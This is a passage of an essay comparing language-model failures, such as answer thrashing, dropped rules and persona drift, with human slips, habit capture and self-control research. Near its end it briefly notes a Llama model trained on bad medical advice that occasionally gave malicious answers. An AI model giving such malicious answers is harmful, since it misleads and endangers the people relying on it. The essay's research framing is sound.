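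The conflict between reading a colour word and naming the colour it's printed in is much like the one between a memorised 48 and a computed 24. A person can usually avoid the error by taking longer. A model can't spend longer on a single token, so it can only write more tokens before answering. People also tend to be more careful after noticing a conflict, whereas Opus 4.6 identified its mistake many times and kept making it.

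The mechanisms in language models and humans seem partly similar. Mann and colleagues found attention heads that promoted a forbidden word and others that suppressed it, which resembles competition between two responses. They didn't look for a mechanism that detects this competition and strengthens the suppression in response.

### Slips of habit

Donald Norman defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), he describes one kind, the capture error, in which a familiar sequence takes over from a less familiar one that starts the same way. For example, someone who had recently played cards was counting photocopied pages and went from "nine, ten" to "Jack, Queen, King".

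In a 1979 study, James Reason collected slips more systematically by having 35 people keep diaries for two weeks. They recorded more than 400 slips. He found that strong habits tend to intrude when people are in familiar surroundings and thinking about something else. Diaries include only the slips that people notice and remember to write down, so they are better evidence of which kinds of slip occur than of how often slips occur.

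In Norman's theory, an intention activates learned sequences of action, and each sequence runs once it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger. A well-practised sequence needs little activation, so a matching situation can set it off even when the person intends something else.

Capture errors are the closest human counterpart to answer thrashing. When Claude Mythos Preview stumbled over variable names in code, it may have been making something very like a capture error, in which the surrounding code triggered a memorised sequence. In the triangle problem, the wording of the question triggered the answer 48. The mechanism also fits Norman's general description, because Anthropic found the "say 48" feature active before the model had done any algebra. This evidence is thin, and it doesn't mean that brains and language models store habits in the same way.

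Most adults who catch themselves saying "Jack" will start again and count correctly. Thrashing persists, which makes it more like an error that small children make. In *An Age-Related Dissociation between Knowing Rules and Using Them* (1996), Zelazo, Frye and Rapus had three-year-olds sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then told them to switch to another, such as shape. Many kept sorting by the old feature, even though they could correctly say where the cards should go under the new rule. Opus 4.6 likewise kept stating the right answer and writing the wrong one. The children may make this error because their ability to override a habit is still developing, whereas a model more likely repeats its mistakes because they stay in its input.

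### Remembering a rule until it is needed

A person can also fail to do something because they forget when the time comes, even if no habit interferes. Einstein and McDaniel developed a standard way to study this in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (1990). They gave people a memory task and asked them to press a key whenever a particular word appeared. People remembered to press the key more often when the word was unusual.

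In later experiments, published in 2005, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues had people sort words into categories while watching for a target. People were better at responding to a whole word, such as "tortoise", than to a syllable, such as "tor". Sorting already required them to read each word for its meaning, so the target word could bring the intention to mind by itself, whereas they had to keep checking for a syllable.

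Mittal used this research to explain why models omitted a required closing phrase more often than they broke a ban. The behaviour is similar, but a person has to recall an intention that has left awareness, whereas a model's rule stays in its input. Both people and models may still depend on a cue at the right moment. If so, and Mittal's method could test this, extra tasks should disrupt a rule tied to a distinctive event, such as adding a note about tax after every price, less than a rule tied to the end of a response.

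### The voice people fall back on

Persona drift is a change in how a model speaks, and linguists have an explanation for similar changes in people. For *The Social Stratification of English in New York City* (1966), William Labov recorded New Yorkers in careful tasks, such as reading word lists, and in relaxed talk. To make them forget the microphone, he sometimes asked about a time they had nearly died. The more closely people attended to their speech, the more they used prestigious pronunciations, such as sounding the "r" in "fourth floor". Labov argued that when people stop monitoring themselves, they return to their vernacular, the way of speaking they learned early in life.

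Allan Bell questioned whether attention was the cause. In *Language Style as Audience Design* (1984), he describes newsreaders in New Zealand who worked for two radio stations in the same building. Their pronunciation changed with the station. They were reading the news on both, so there is little reason to think they paid more attention to their speech on one than on the other. Bell concluded that speakers mainly adapt to their audience.

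A pirate persona fading into the default assistant resembles Labov's speaker relaxing into the vernacular, but the order of learning differs. People learn their vernacular first, while a model learns its assistant voice in post-training, after it has learned to continue almost any text. By Labov's reasoning, a model that stopped monitoring itself should fall back on something like raw web text, but this happens only in odd cases, such as when it repeats one word many times. The shared term "attention" is also misleading, because Labov uses it for people listening to themselves, while in a model it refers to numerical weights on earlier tokens.

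Bell's account fits the model results better. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted most of the variation in how assistant-like a reply was. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models lost an assigned character faster when handling ordinary requests than in interviews of the same length. Both results describe behaviour and don't imply that a model has a social sense of its audience.

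### What a lapse reveals

People often treat a lapse as a glimpse of someone's true character. Sigmund Freud made the best-known case for this in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901). In one of his examples, the president of the lower house of the Austrian parliament opened a sitting by declaring it closed, which Freud took to mean that the president wished it were already over. Norman's theory explains the slip without a hidden wish, because someone who regularly opens and closes sittings has two very similar announcements ready. To tell the explanations apart, one would have to test whether slips match people's wishes more often than habit alone would predict.

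In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly gives a stronger argument that lapses can be revealing. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but when he gets the chance he can't do it. Huck thinks this is weakness. Arpaly argues that he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being, and that his failure to act on his stated principle expresses this view of Jim better than the principle does.

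Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) supports the opposite verdict in other cases. It describes an addict who takes a drug while desperately wanting not to be moved by the craving for it. Taking the drug shows how strong the craving is, but the addict sides with the desire to refrain, which makes that desire more truly the addict's own.

Intuition is an unreliable way to choose between these views. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe asked people about a man who was attracted to other men but whose religious beliefs condemned homosexuality. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self. People seem to assign to the true self whatever they consider good. Similarly, people's hopes or fears about AI may influence whether they see a model's outburst as its real nature or as a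 mere glitch.

Experiments on tired people give some reason to doubt that strain simply exposes a hidden self, because tired people played more aggressively but were no more selfish with money. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* (Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 447 adults spent about 45 minutes on tasks that either did or didn't require self-control, then played games for money. In a first study of 44 people, 86% of those who hadn't exerted self-control chose the peaceful option in a game about seizing resources, compared with 41% of those who had. A larger second study also found more aggressive play among people who had exerted self-control. But in games about dividing money, the two groups were about equally generous.

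Strain may also change what people want. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* reports that people respond more strongly to rewards after exerting self-control, so a tired person who takes the cake might be acting on a desire that the effort has strengthened. The cake experiment supports the more limited point that people can act against a judgement they still hold, because students who had to remember seven digits chose the cake more often without having a higher opinion of it.

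The unmasking view applies to a model only if the model has preferences of its own underneath its manner and keeping up that manner takes an effort that can fail. Asvin G. and Lindsey's results count against such effort in the default assistant, since the models they tested were most certain of their next token when writing as themselves. The view fits an instructed pirate persona somewhat better, because the model's next-token entropy is slightly higher in that voice and the assistant's voice tends to return when the pirate's fades. But the assistant's voice could return just because training reinforced it the most.

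Frankfurt's view applies to a model only if something in the model can oppose a habit, as the addict opposes the craving. Opus 4.6 wrote that it kept giving 48 by accident, which sounds like disowning the answer. A model can produce such a sentence because people write that way after a mistake, so the sentence is weak evidence that anything in the model opposed the habit.

It is more useful to ask how widely each tendency operates. Opus 4.6 did arithmetic correctly on a huge range of problems, whereas it gave the answer 48 on only one. Its usual composure is also better evidence of its character than a few frantic transcripts are. A rare lapse can still be important, though. The Llama model trained on bad medical advice gave malicious answers only occasionally, but they reflected a wider change.
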